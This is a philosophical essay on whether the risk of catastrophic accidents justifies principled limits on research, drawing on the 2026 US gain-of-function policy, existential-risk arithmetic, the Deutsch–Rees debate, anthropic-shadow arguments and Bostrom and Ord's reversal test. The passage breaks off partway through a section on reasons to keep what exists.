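# Are There Principled Limits on Scientific and Technological Progress When Accidents Could Be Catastrophic?

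## What would a principled limit on progress be?

A principled limit on progress is a general reason for not pursuing some knowledge or technology. It differs from ordinary obstacles to research, such as a shortage of money, skill or safeguards, which disappear once somebody supplies what is missing. People have long argued about such limits on weapons and experiments on human subjects. The narrower dispute over catastrophic accidents concerns work that competent people do in good faith but that might still destroy civilisation through a mistake. The physicist David Deutsch and the astronomer Martin Rees have debated it. Deutsch holds that more knowledge is always the remedy, while Rees holds that some experiments call for restraint.

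Limits on the content of research are fairly new in the laboratory sciences. The biologist David Baltimore wrote in *Limiting science* (1978) that molecular biology had grown up in "an era of almost complete permissiveness", with researchers free to set their own priorities. Governments have since become more willing to name research they do not want done. On July 20, 2026, the American government issued the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which mainly targets "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a germ or toxin more harmful. According to the policy, some such work should not go ahead "in any circumstance". The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, described this in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) as the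 first explicit prohibition of its kind. The policy is a useful example because writing it required deciding exactly what to forbid and for how long, which philosophical discussion often leaves vague.

### What a limit restricts, and when it ends

A limit can apply to a question, an experiment, a publication or a finished technology. Writers on "forbidden knowledge" tend not to distinguish between these, but a person can reasonably accept one limit and reject the rest.

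Forbidding a question means that nobody should look for the answer by any method. Proposals of this kind usually concern social harm. Silk (2019), in *Forbidden Knowledge in Scientific Research*, describes the philosopher Janet Kourany's view that scientists who study differences between racial groups should turn to race as an explanation only after social explanations have failed. A limit on an experiment is weaker because it leaves open other ways to find the answer. The US Government refuses to fund work that would create a more dangerous germ, but it does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of novel biological agents, unless foreign institutions or people on its list of concern take part.

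A limit can apply to publication after an experiment is finished. In *Existential Risks* (2014), Rees recalls that researchers who found it surprisingly easy to make an influenza virus both virulent and transmissible then came under pressure to redact details of their paper. Limits can also apply to finished technologies. Nearly every country bans chemical weapons, although chemists have known how to make them since the First World War.

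Where a limit should apply depends on where the harm would start. If the danger is what a reader might do with a result, the experiment itself may be harmless, and restricting publication could be enough. But restricting publication would come too late to prevent an accident during the experiment.

Limits also differ in what would end them. A permanent ban sets no condition for ending. A conditional ban holds until somebody shows that the work is safe, and a limit on pace forbids no particular work but delays all of it. The American policy combines an outright ban with a conditional rule for borderline projects, which may receive funding once an independent panel finds that they are not dangerous gain-of-function research. An earlier suspension of borderline work also stays in force until the agencies have set up the new reviews. British law on animal experiments is conditional throughout,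 requiring separate licences for the scientist, the laboratory and the research programme (New Humanist, 2022).

In practice, there is no sharp line between permanent and conditional limits. The American ban sounds absolute, but it covers only federally funded work, and officials must review it at least every four years. Assessors are also instructed, in a footnote to the definition of the forbidden research, to weigh the possible medical benefit against the harm. In effect, the government has made a judgment about harms and benefits and applied it to a whole class of work.

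A conditional ban can become permanent in practice if nobody can meet its condition. Rees notes that designers of nuclear power stations have to convince regulators that the chance of a meltdown is below one in a million per year. He thinks the public might properly ask for one in a billion, or even one in a trillion, for an experiment that threatened the entire Earth. But if a congressional committee asked him whether the chance that he was wrong was less than one in a billion, he would be uncomfortable saying yes.

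### Accident and intent

Accidental misuse is catastrophic harm that nobody intended, caused by error, escape or an unforeseen effect of work done in good faith. Deliberate misuse is the use of knowledge or technology by someone who means to do harm. Accidents of all three kinds are familiar. An engineer misplaces a decimal point when calculating the load on a footbridge, and the bridge falls. A technician catches the virus he is studying and takes it home to his family. Chemists choose a refrigerant because it is safe to breathe, and decades later it turns out to thin the ozone layer. An example of deliberate misuse is the 2001 attack in which somebody posted letters laced with anthrax to American senators and journalists. According to *Dual-use decision making*, the attack infected twenty-two people, five of whom died.

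Many authors reserve "misuse" for malicious or unethical use. Rees also includes accidents, writing of misuse "by error or by design", and he calls the two biological forms "bioerror" and "bioterror". Regulators make the same distinction. In the American policy, biosafety covers unintentional exposure and release, while biosecurity covers theft, unauthorised access and intentional release.

Most of the literature focuses on deliberate misuse and discusses it as a problem of dual-use research, meaning research whose results can be used for both good and harm. In a standard example, made public in 2001, Australian scientists engineered a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice. Their work might have helped to control plagues of rodents, but someone who read it might have tried something similar on a poxvirus that infects people. Policy used to focus on technologies and materials,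 which officials can stop at a border. According to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, concern has since shifted to research itself, as an influential 2004 American report on biotechnology and terrorism illustrates.

The philosopher Thomas Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, describes the problem as one in which someone is considering a project that will probably create or spread scientific knowledge, the knowledge could serve good or bad ends, and the risk of bad use is high enough to make it unclear whether going ahead is permissible. Laboratory accidents fit this description poorly, because they can happen without anyone misusing the knowledge. Some research raises both worries. The influenza papers alarmed people partly because terrorists might read them and partly because other laboratories might repeat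 the experiments with worse containment.

The distinction between deliberate misuse and accidents matters because the remedies differ. Vetting people, locking up materials and keeping recipes secret can guard against misuse, but these measures do little to prevent mistakes, which well-meaning researchers also make. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes the same distinction for artificial intelligence. It matches customer checks and stronger cybersecurity with malicious intent, and clearer accountability and the analysis of past failures with unintentional harm. Catastrophic accidents differ from others because a single one may leave nobody to analyze what went wrong.

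Good intentions also change the moral argument, though less than one might expect. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, sets out the doctrine of double effect, which allows an act with a foreseen bad effect if the act is not wrong in itself, the agent does not intend the bad effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good outweighs the bad. A well-meaning experimenter who might start a pandemic by accident usually meets the first three conditions, so whether the work is permissible depends on the fourth. A case for limits on this kind of work therefore has to rest on how large the harm could be and how likely it is.

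### Losses that cannot be made good

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) rates the seriousness of a risk by its scope (how many people it affects, including future generations), its severity and its probability. Existential risks are at the extreme end of both scope and severity. Even a horrifying event does not qualify if humanity could eventually recover from it. Bostrom's earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), uses the technical term "endurable" for such events, including a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade.

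Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, gave a reason to draw the line at extinction even though a lesser disaster might kill billions. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the survivors' descendants might have a billion years ahead of them. Bostrom estimates that if the Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, the future could hold at least 10<sup>16</sup> human lives, all of which would be lost through extinction. Measuring the loss this way assumes that a future life is worth as much as a present one, which Bostrom adopts as a simplification and many people would dispute.

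A second reason does not depend on any view about future people. Societies mostly learn to handle dangerous technologies by having accidents and correcting what caused them. That process can continue after a recoverable disaster, despite terrible losses, but not after an existential one. The absence of an existential disaster so far also proves little, since nobody would have been left to record one.

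Economists model such risks over time with a hazard rate, the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Even a small hazard rate makes catastrophe nearly certain over a long enough period if it never falls. At a constant rate of one in a thousand per year, the risk is a little under 10 per cent per century, and humanity has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. For comparison, Bostrom reported in 2013 that people who had examined the question typically put the risk for this century at 10 to 20 per cent, though he warned that these figures rest heavily on subjective judgement.

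Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give a general rule. If X is the sum of the hazard rate over all future time, the chance that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe of its own making is e<sup>−X</sup>. X is a cumulative risk and can exceed one. If the hazard rate stays constant, X grows without limit and the chance of long-run survival is zero. If the rate starts at one in a thousand a year and halves every century, X is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 82 per cent. Long-run survival therefore requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero fast enough to keep X finite. Natural hazards add very little risk on human timescales. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate of less than one in 870,000 per year.

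To judge whether stopping progress is safer than continuing, one must first decide whether stopping permanently counts as an existential catastrophe, and definitions differ. Bostrom includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes near the technology it could have had, and one of his scenarios is a stable world regime that blocks further technological change. On his account, a sufficiently thorough and lasting limit on progress would itself be an existential catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner define the term by loss of human welfare, so a comfortable standstill would presumably not count. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it "not completely clear what this notion amounts to" and surveys several candidates, including loss of expected value and loss of potential.

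### The opposed theses

One thesis is that no principled limits exist, because more knowledge is always the remedy and stopping is the greater danger. Its defenders can accept that accidents happen and that laboratories should be secure. They start from the fact that dangerous technologies already exist. A civilisation that halts progress stays at whatever hazard rate it has reached, and a constant rate above zero is eventually fatal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a setback that returns the world to 1924. Humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards again, and with enough repetitions a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable. In the later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object that much earlier work treats stagnation as perfectly safe. Research also produces vaccines, early warning and better theories of what can go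 wrong, and nobody can say in advance which piece of it will matter, so people who prohibit research cannot know what protection they are giving up.

The opposite thesis is that some discoveries carry risks no benefit can justify. Most benefits are bounded, and people can often get them later or by another route, whereas the loss of everything is unbounded and irreversible. If nobody would survive a failure, nobody can refine the safeguards by trial and error, and the confidence required beforehand may exceed what any scientific argument can supply. Skill and goodwill reduce the chance of error without removing it. On this view, some work should therefore not be done, whoever proposes it and whatever they hope to find. Rees agrees only in part. He wants physicists to be precautionary about experiments that create conditions without precedent anywhere in the cosmos, but he also quotes the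 physicist Freeman Dyson on "the hidden cost of saying no".

Other positions fall between these and would restrict something without restricting everything. One is that science as a whole should go more slowly so that safeguards can keep up. Another, called differential technological development, is to speed up protective technologies and delay dangerous ones. A third is relinquishment, which means giving up particular technologies altogether. The strongest candidates for relinquishment would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls black balls, technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them. The mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could remove single technologies and leave the rest of science running, while the computer scientist Bill Joy favoured trying.

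These positions are easier to combine than the rhetoric on either side suggests, because someone can want science to go faster and still want one experiment never done. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a general case for faster progress, but in the same paper they allow that supporting vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may lower the risk from pandemics more than any overall change of speed.

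Limits on particular items hold back little other research, provided that they stay particular. The philosopher Heather Douglas told New Humanist that bans must be explicit, known to everyone, open to challenge and precisely targeted. Her example of a failure is a 1996 American budget rider that barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using injury-prevention money to promote gun control. The agency read it as a bar on all research into gun violence, and Congress did not clear up the misunderstanding until 2018. The 2026 policy is quite specific in places. For example, a footnote includes in the forbidden class the creation of mirror organisms, which are life built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules. Elsewhere the policy depends on whether an experiment "could result in significant negative societal consequences", which leaves much to the assessor's judgment.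 Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that some infectious-disease specialists fear the restrictions, due to take effect in mid-November 2026, will leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak.

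## Is more knowledge always the remedy?

David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, makes the fullest case that more knowledge is always the remedy. He set it out in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and has defended it in interviews since. He calls his position optimism, which he describes in *The Principle of Optimism* as first of all "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success".

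1. Anything that the laws of physics do not forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge.
2. So whenever people fail to prevent an evil, it is because they did not know enough.
3. Problems never run out, since every solution creates new ones, but all of them are soluble.
4. Nobody can predict the content of future knowledge, so nobody can say which problems are coming or which discoveries will solve them.
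5. A society that stops learning will sooner or later meet a problem that it did not foresee and cannot solve. No level of knowledge is a safe place to stop.

Deutsch also claims that open societies, which tolerate dissent and correct their own errors, create knowledge faster than closed ones, so they can keep ahead of people who want to destroy them.

### What knowledge can achieve

The first step is what Deutsch calls the "momentous dichotomy", that either a law of physics forbids a transformation of matter or people can achieve it with enough knowledge. If a transformation stayed impossible however much people knew, that impossibility would be a regularity in nature, and a law of physics would explain it.

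The writer Sam Harris worried that this might be a verbal trick, like the old proofs that God must exist because he is perfect by definition. In his interview with Deutsch, *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), Harris offered a counterexample in which two surgeons are on an island with a friend who has appendicitis. They know exactly how to remove an appendix, but they have no instruments, and everything on the island has the consistency of soft cheese. The surgeons cannot perform the appendectomy even though no law of physics forbids appendectomies.

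Deutsch accepted the example. He said that if the island has no metal, there may be no knowledge on it that could save the patient. He counts this as a restriction that physics places on people at a particular time and place. Similarly, the speed of light prevents anyone from reaching the nearest star within a year but not from getting there eventually. His dichotomy concerns general tasks, such as turning one kind of matter into another.

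That answer preserves the dichotomy, but it is a considerable concession. Any particular catastrophe has to be prevented in a particular place and by a deadline. A city facing a new epidemic has only its existing laboratories and perhaps a few weeks, so it is in much the same position as the surgeons.

The second step, that all evils come from a lack of knowledge, depends on what counts as knowledge. Deutsch includes moral and political understanding, and in Horgan's interview *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* he says that even war is due to a lack of knowledge. Such a broad definition makes the claim hard to refute, because one can always name something people could have known that would have prevented whatever went wrong. It also makes the claim less useful to someone deciding whether to run an experiment, since more virology may not help if the missing knowledge is how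 to keep the peace or run a safe laboratory.

Deutsch would reply that nobody can tell in advance which research will help. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he said that if people in 1900 had been asked how the world would generate plenty of electricity in 2000, they would never have pointed to the properties of the uranium atom. Winning the Second World War turned out to require pure mathematics and skill at crossword puzzles. This is a serious argument against closing whole fields, but a weaker one against forbidding a single experiment, since researchers can often reach the same answer by another route.

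### Soluble and solved in time

According to Deutsch, people fail "because we did not know enough, in time". Others tend to leave out "in time" when they repeat the idea. Pinker's favourite version, for example, is that problems are inevitable, problems are solvable, and solutions create new problems. The science journalist John Horgan, who gave Deutsch's book a rave review, complains in *The Infinite Optimism of David Deutsch* (2025) that its outlook is too easily reduced to slogans.

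A soluble problem will eventually be solved if people keep looking, but survival requires solving every deadly problem before it strikes. Suppose that a civilisation faces a long series of soluble but potentially fatal problems, and has a 99 per cent chance of solving each one in time. Its chance of surviving 200 of them is about 13 per cent. For long-term survival, the chance of failure on each problem would have to keep falling. That could happen, since knowledge builds on itself, but the problems being soluble does not guarantee it.

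Deutsch told Harris that people *can* survive, but that nothing guarantees the survival of civilisation or of the species. He found it plausible that people would learn to keep civilisation stable indefinitely, and also plausible that they would not. He called the fear of failing "very rational", because without it people would not put in enough work.

Deutsch's own field, quantum computation, shows how late a discovery can come. He told Walker that scientists already had a deep knowledge of both quantum theory and computation in the 1930s, 1940s and 1950s, yet nobody thought of treating computation as a branch of physics until the 1980s. Deutsch blames this delay of about thirty years on the culture of science, which in his view had turned away from fundamental questions, rather than on any law of physics. No lives depended on quantum computers in the 1950s, but a similar delay in developing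 a vaccine during a pandemic could be deadly.

Some of the delay comes from the time experiments take, not from culture. Deutsch doubts that an artificial intelligence could improve itself explosively, partly because better hardware requires experiments, which "can't be done instantaneously, no matter how fast it thinks". Pinker made the same point about clinical trials. It also applies to remedies. However clever researchers are, they have to wait to see whether a vaccine protects people, and the disease keeps spreading in the meantime.

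### The danger of standing still

Deutsch argues that a society that stopped creating new dangers, for fear that solutions would come too late, would eventually die out anyway. He asked Harris to imagine a society a million times richer than ours in which everybody does the same thing all the time and nobody really suffers. Over tens or hundreds of millions of years, he said, a nearby supernova or something similar would destroy it.

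This is a good argument against stopping for ever, but a much weaker one against waiting ten years. Rees thinks humanity would probably have a million years before a natural disaster as bad as an all-out nuclear war. He puts the chance of a globally catastrophic asteroid impact at about one in 100,000 over a lifetime, which is one in eight million per year if a lifetime is eighty years. Even if the world dropped all work on asteroid defence for a decade, the chance of such an impact in that time would be about one in 800,000. Postponing a single dangerous experiment would presumably do far less harm.

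A halt would leave the world exposed both to natural disasters and to the weapons it already has. But I think Deutsch's reading of history provides a better argument against even a temporary stop. He says that for nearly all of human existence, nothing improved noticeably within a person's lifetime. Several societies tried to establish a tradition of criticism, and every attempt failed except the European Enlightenment. If he is right, open inquiry is fragile, and a society that gets used to forbidding things may find it hard to start again. That is a reason to fear broad, open-ended limits more than narrow ones.

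### Putting odds on the unknown

Deutsch also uses the unpredictability of knowledge to argue against estimates of catastrophic risk. He thinks people who ask for someone's "p(doom)", the probability that artificial intelligence will kill everyone, are setting a trap. Answering zero amounts to claiming that no evidence could change your mind. Someone who answers one in a million will be told that this is far too high a risk of human extinction, and that they must accept any precaution, however drastic. In his view the number describes what someone believes, and the outcome depends on vast numbers of unknown forces. He thinks people would do better to discuss what would happen if somebody built a particular machine.

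Pinker was more charitable, pointing to research in which forecasters who put numbers on their expectations, and adjust them as news arrives, regularly beat pundits with big ideas. But he conceded that in cases of "spectacular ignorance" people may be picking numbers at random.

Deutsch had made a similar case in a 2011 talk in Oxford, saying that attempts to predict the unknowable are biased towards bad outcomes. People discussing the talk online asked how he could know the direction of the bias if the outcome is unknowable. One of them proposed a test in which someone is offered odds on an event and has to bet, but can choose which side to take. As the odds change, they will switch sides at some point, and that point serves as their probability whether or not they believe in such probabilities. Regulators are in a similar position, because they have to approve or refuse an experiment, and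 either decision implies some view of the odds.

Deutsch's complaint has force against anyone who uses a made-up number to justify unlimited sacrifice, but unpredictability doesn't help the optimist either. A person in 1900 who could not foresee nuclear power could not foresee nuclear weapons. If we can't tell which discovery will save civilisation, we can't promise that it will arrive before the one that threatens it. We are left with the evidence about each particular experiment, which is what Deutsch wanted to discuss.

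### Enemies, and accidents without enemies

When Horgan asked Deutsch what worried him most, Deutsch said that people with evil ideologies could hold weapons of mass destruction, and that nobody had a plan for defending against them. So although he claims that open societies can stay ahead, he doesn't claim that they are safe. He told Walker that nuclear weapons in the hands of Enlightenment countries deter hostile states from attacking with biological ones, which gives the world "decades of leeway" to deal with those states. But he also said that making nuclear weapons takes a much smaller share of a country's wealth than it did in 1944, and that the share will keep falling. He thinks "we're doomed" unless the Enlightenment eventually spreads to the bad actors.

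There are reasons to doubt that defence can always outrun attack, even with a lead in knowledge:

- Attackers do not have to make discoveries of their own. They can read what open societies publish.
- Defenders have to stop every attack that could end civilisation, while an attacker has to succeed only once. Deutsch said as much to Harris: knowledge "need only be misused once to end the whole project of humanity".
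- Deterrence works on governments that have something to lose. Rees expects millions of people to be able to misuse biotechnology before long, and one of them might be a fanatic who thinks there are too many humans.

None of this proves that attackers must win. Defenders usually have more people and more money, and the balance between attack and defense may differ between computer viruses and biological ones. When Walker raised the danger from malevolent or incompetent people, Pinker mentioned someone using artificial intelligence to engineer a supervirus. He said we do not know whether the white hats will outsmart the black hats.

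Accidents are a different problem because there is no enemy to outpace. Safety depends on whether researchers learn what an experiment will do before they learn how to do it, and faster research speeds up both kinds of learning. If an open society reaches a dangerous experiment first, the slower progress of closed societies does not protect it.

Open criticism can still help, since colleagues may find the flaw in a plan before anyone carries it out. Before the first atomic bomb test, Hans Bethe and two other physicists examined whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and concluded that there was a large margin of safety. Deutsch could fairly claim this as a success for knowledge, but it was a success because they did the work before the test. A rule that requires scientists to do such work first, and to wait if the answer is unclear, is a conditional limit on research.

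Deutsch compares people in the West to passengers on a well-designed submarine who think they are in a motorboat and are about to open the hatches for a nicer view, which would cause a catastrophe without any enemy. He was talking about how poorly people understand what keeps civilisation stable, but a well-meaning experimenter could make the same mistake. Bizcommunity, a business news site, reports that he rejects both "blind optimism", which means proceeding as if one knew that nothing bad would happen, and the precautionary principle, which he considers blind pessimism.

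### The debate with Rees

Deutsch and Rees debated in public on October 15, 2015. The RSA, a London society for the arts and sciences that helped organise the event, presented it as a test of whether optimism about knowledge could withstand "a new emphasis on risk". According to organism.earth's *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (2015), Deutsch argued that all problems stem from a lack of knowledge. Rees described himself as optimistic about technology but pessimistic about politics, and he warned of catastrophic risks. According to organism.earth's *David Deutsch*, Deutsch thought that people would merge with machines rather than be taken over by them, and he said this merging had begun about six thousand years ago with the invention of writing. Audience members raised inequality, ethics and governance, and the need for public discussion to guide science responsibly.

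In Planetary Ecology's *On the future* (2019), Rees explained his mixture of optimism and pessimism by saying that we already have enough scientific knowledge to give everyone a good life, and that the failure to do so is political and ethical. He is not asking for science to stop, and in RSA's *If science is to save us* (2022) he says the world could minimise new hazards by changing the priorities of its technological effort and improving its educational and research institutions.

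But Rees has little faith in voluntary restraint. Biologists called for a moratorium on certain genetic experiments in the 1970s, but he thinks such self-regulation is far less likely now because the research community is larger, more international and under more commercial pressure. He fears that "anything that can be done will be done, somewhere".

Part of the disagreement is about words. When people fail to use what they know, Rees calls it a political failure, while Deutsch would say they lack political knowledge. But the difference matters to someone deciding what to do about a dangerous technology today. Rees takes the weakness of present institutions as a reason for caution. Deutsch expects institutions to improve through the same process of criticism that improves science, and he would not want the decision to rest on a forecast that they will fail.

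The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 suggests that Rees has a point about timing. By Rees's account, President Kennedy later put the probability of war during the crisis at between one in three and even. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, said long afterwards that Kennedy and Khrushchev had been "lucky as well as wise". Physicists had learned how to build hydrogen bombs years before governments learned how to manage the danger. Rees and Deutsch could both agree that more political knowledge was the remedy, but Deutsch's principle does not guarantee that the knowledge needed to manage the next dangerous technology will come before the technology itself.

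### The exception that Deutsch allows

Near the end of Deutsch's dialogue with Pinker, Walker asked whether either man could name a technology whose development it would be reasonable to halt or slow. Pinker suggested gain-of-function research on virulent viruses. Deutsch agreed that halting research altogether could sometimes be a good idea. He could not think of an example at first, but then said that gain-of-function research might be one in some circumstances. He worried that not everybody would obey a moratorium, and that bad actors certainly would not if they stood to gain a military advantage.

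The objection that some laboratories would ignore a moratorium is strong when the danger is an arms race, but much weaker when the danger is an accident. Suppose ten laboratories are doing the same risky work, each with the same small chance of a disastrous leak. If seven stop, the total risk falls by about 70 per cent, even if the other three carry on.

Pinker also raised the possibility of not making the effort to develop a dangerous technology. He wondered whether anyone would have built an atomic bomb without a war against the Nazis, and whether explosives in deep ocean faults could set off tsunamis, a weapon that might exist if some country had pursued it on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Deutsch thought that holding back would have delayed nuclear weapons only for a finite time. But a finite delay can be enough if a remedy is on its way. Deutsch values the "decades of leeway" that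 deterrence provides, and a moratorium that provided the same decades could be as valuable if people used them to learn how to do the work safely.

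## Should change be presumed good?

New technology in effect gets the benefit of the doubt, since anyone who proposes a moratorium has to justify it, while researchers rarely have to justify carrying on. The main argument for this is that most new technologies have turned out well, so the next one probably will too.

### The record so far

The record of past change is impressive. Worldwide, more than four in ten children died before their fifth birthday in 1800, and fewer than four in a hundred do now. Life expectancy at birth has risen from about 32 years in 1900 to about 73. Income per person, after inflation, is more than ten times what it was in 1820.

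In an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker discusses this kind of progress alongside predictions of disaster that failed. Mass starvation did not happen, because farmers learned to grow more food and people chose to have fewer children as they escaped poverty. Minerals did not run out, because rising prices led people to use less and find substitutes. Before January 1, 2000, computer specialists warned that programs storing years as two digits would crash planes and melt down reactors. The world spent about $100 billion on reprogramming, and almost nothing happened at midnight. Pinker adds that false alarms can be deadly, citing the fears about Iraqi nuclear weapons that helped justify the 2003 invasion.

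A predicted disaster can fail to happen because people acted on the warning. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* makes this objection about the Y2K computer bug, quoting the forecaster Paul Saffo: "you never get credit for the disasters you avert". Pinker answers that many countries and small businesses did nothing about the bug and had no trouble either. The ozone layer is a clearer case. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain refrigerants would damage it, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of them.

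The record also comes from a world in which people tested, regulated and sometimes banned new products. In 1960, the American drug reviewer Frances Kelsey held back thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in countries that had approved it. We therefore can't infer much from the good results about how technology would have turned out if everybody had presumed it safe.

### What survivors can observe

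People can only look back on a past that somebody survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes catastrophes seem rarer than they are. Their example is a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, in Sumatra, which may have come close to ending humanity 74,000 years ago. Suppose that the chance of such an eruption in a given period is one half, and that humanity would have a one in ten chance of surviving it. Now imagine 1,000 planets like Earth:

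- 500 have no eruption, and all of these still have inhabitants.
- 500 have an eruption, and 50 of these still have inhabitants.

Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets have an eruption in their past, so inhabitants who took that frequency as the true risk would put it at 9 per cent instead of 50, too low by a factor of 5.5. In general, if P is the chance of a catastrophe and Q the chance of surviving it, the share of survivors with a catastrophe in their past is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). When Q is zero, the share is zero however large P is.

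Ćirković and colleagues apply this to particle colliders. In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that colliders were safe because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and Moon at higher energies for 4.5 billion years. The objection is that if one of those collisions had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to discuss it. Max Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid this problem by using the ages of planets. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late.

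Teruji Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the worry is mistaken. On this view, we should judge the risk by the evidence we have, whether or not we could have had different evidence, and long survival is evidence that the risk is low. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet have records of eleven periods, with one eruption. If the chance of an eruption in each period was one half, the planet had only a 0.14 per cent chance of lasting that long. If it was one in eleven, the planet had a 39 per cent chance. Together, the planet's survival and its record of one eruption favour the lower figure by about 72 to 1. One head in eleven coin tosses would be equally strong evidence against the coin being fair.

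Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history from a safe distance. She would exist whether or not the Earth had a fatal eruption, but she has the same records as we do, so he thinks we should reach the same estimate as she does. His argument assumes that we should match our beliefs to known chances as usual, even when the outcome affects how many observers there are, and he expects some philosophers to dispute this. An online critique, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also concludes that the simple way of estimating catastrophic risk is probably fine, though its author acknowledges a high chance of having missed something.

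I think Thomas has the better argument about volcanoes and asteroids, which have left long records, but dangerous technologies have short records and untried ones have none. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. If these weapons had a 10 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, we would have had about one chance in 5,000 of getting this far, so we can reasonably dismiss that figure. But at 1 per cent per year the chance would be 44 per cent, so surviving this long barely helps us distinguish that level of danger from no danger at all.

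### Many good results and one bad one

Suppose a civilisation develops 100 technologies, each of which has a one in 1,000 chance of destroying it and otherwise brings a moderate benefit. There is a 90 per cent chance that all 100 turn out well. Even with that perfect record, whether the technologies were worth the risk depends on how bad the catastrophe would have been. If the harm would have been more than 999 times the benefit of one success, each technology's expected harm exceeded its expected benefit.

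Ruling out a small risk takes a very large number of safe trials. After *n* independent trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence level, 300 safe trials rule out a failure rate above about one in 100, and ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million.

Averages can mislead too. Wars and some other disasters roughly follow a power law, in which extreme events are rare but not as rare as one might expect. Suppose an event 100 times as deadly is only ten times as rare. The bigger events then account for more expected deaths than the smaller ones, even though a short record will probably contain only small ones. Pinker accepts that data on extreme events are too scattered to measure the risk, and writes that "all we know is that very bad things can happen". He is criticizing people who put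 numbers on the risk of doomsday, but his point applies equally to anyone who infers safety from a good average.

### The bias towards what we have

People can also be too suspicious of change. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the way things are. One of their examples is a survey of Californian electricity customers, who chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred what they had, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group was getting. In that second group, 58.3 per cent preferred their own service, and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one.

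To detect this bias, Bostrom and Ord propose a reversal test. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad overall, and that decreasing it would be bad too, they need to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side, since most possible levels are not better than those around them. If they have no good explanation, they may have status quo bias. The main example is a safe way of raising human intelligence. Most people who oppose it would also oppose lowering intelligence.

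The double reversal test adds a story:

1. A chemical pollutes the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but a safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to compensate. It seems clear that people should use the therapy.
2. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear, and people will become more intelligent than they were before the accident. It would be absurd to put poison in the water to prevent this.
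3. The result is the same as if people had used the therapy without any pollution. So there is a strong case for using it even if the water is clean.

The simple test applies easily to the pace of research. Someone who thinks doubling the pace would be reckless should say whether halving it would be an improvement. If they think it wouldn't be, they need to explain why a pace that depends on budgets, patent law and luck happens to be about right. But people who want science to slow down or speed up both pass the test, because only defenders of the present pace need to give that explanation.

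To apply the double test, suppose that a recession threatens to cut research by a third and governments spend extra money to prevent the cut. When the recession ends, the extra money would push research above its old pace. Many people would say that governments should not withdraw it, which suggests that faster research would have been good all along. But cancelling a grant is very different from poisoning a reservoir, and someone who worries about engineered viruses might well want some of the grants cancelled.

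The tests have other limits when applied to research:

- Changing course can cost more than it is worth. Bostrom and Ord mention America's reluctance to adopt the metric system, but they point out that such costs come once while the benefits last. Faster research keeps producing new things for regulators and laboratories to adapt to, so its transition costs recur every year.
- Some changes are irreversible. A government that finds research too slow can speed it up later, but nobody can make the world forget how to build a dangerous virus. That is a reason to hesitate before going faster, even for someone who doubts that the present pace is ideal.
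- The tests are for quantities that can go up or down. A single experiment either happens or doesn't, and there is no opposite of creating a mirror organism.

Bostrom and Ord reply to concerns about risk that uncertainty includes unexpected benefits, and that greater intelligence might protect humanity from other dangers. This is a fair reply, but accusing opponents of bias does not settle the factual question of whether a particular technology removes more danger than it adds. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than its inventors thought, and that they overlooked one way of answering it.

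### Reasons to keep what exists

A preference for existing things can be reasonable. The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Suppose a town could replace its medieval church with a finer building. If only the amount of value mattered, the town should do it, but people can value the church as the particular thing it is, and some also value it because of their own connection to it. Cohen adds that we have to accept some things as given instead of trying to reshape everything.

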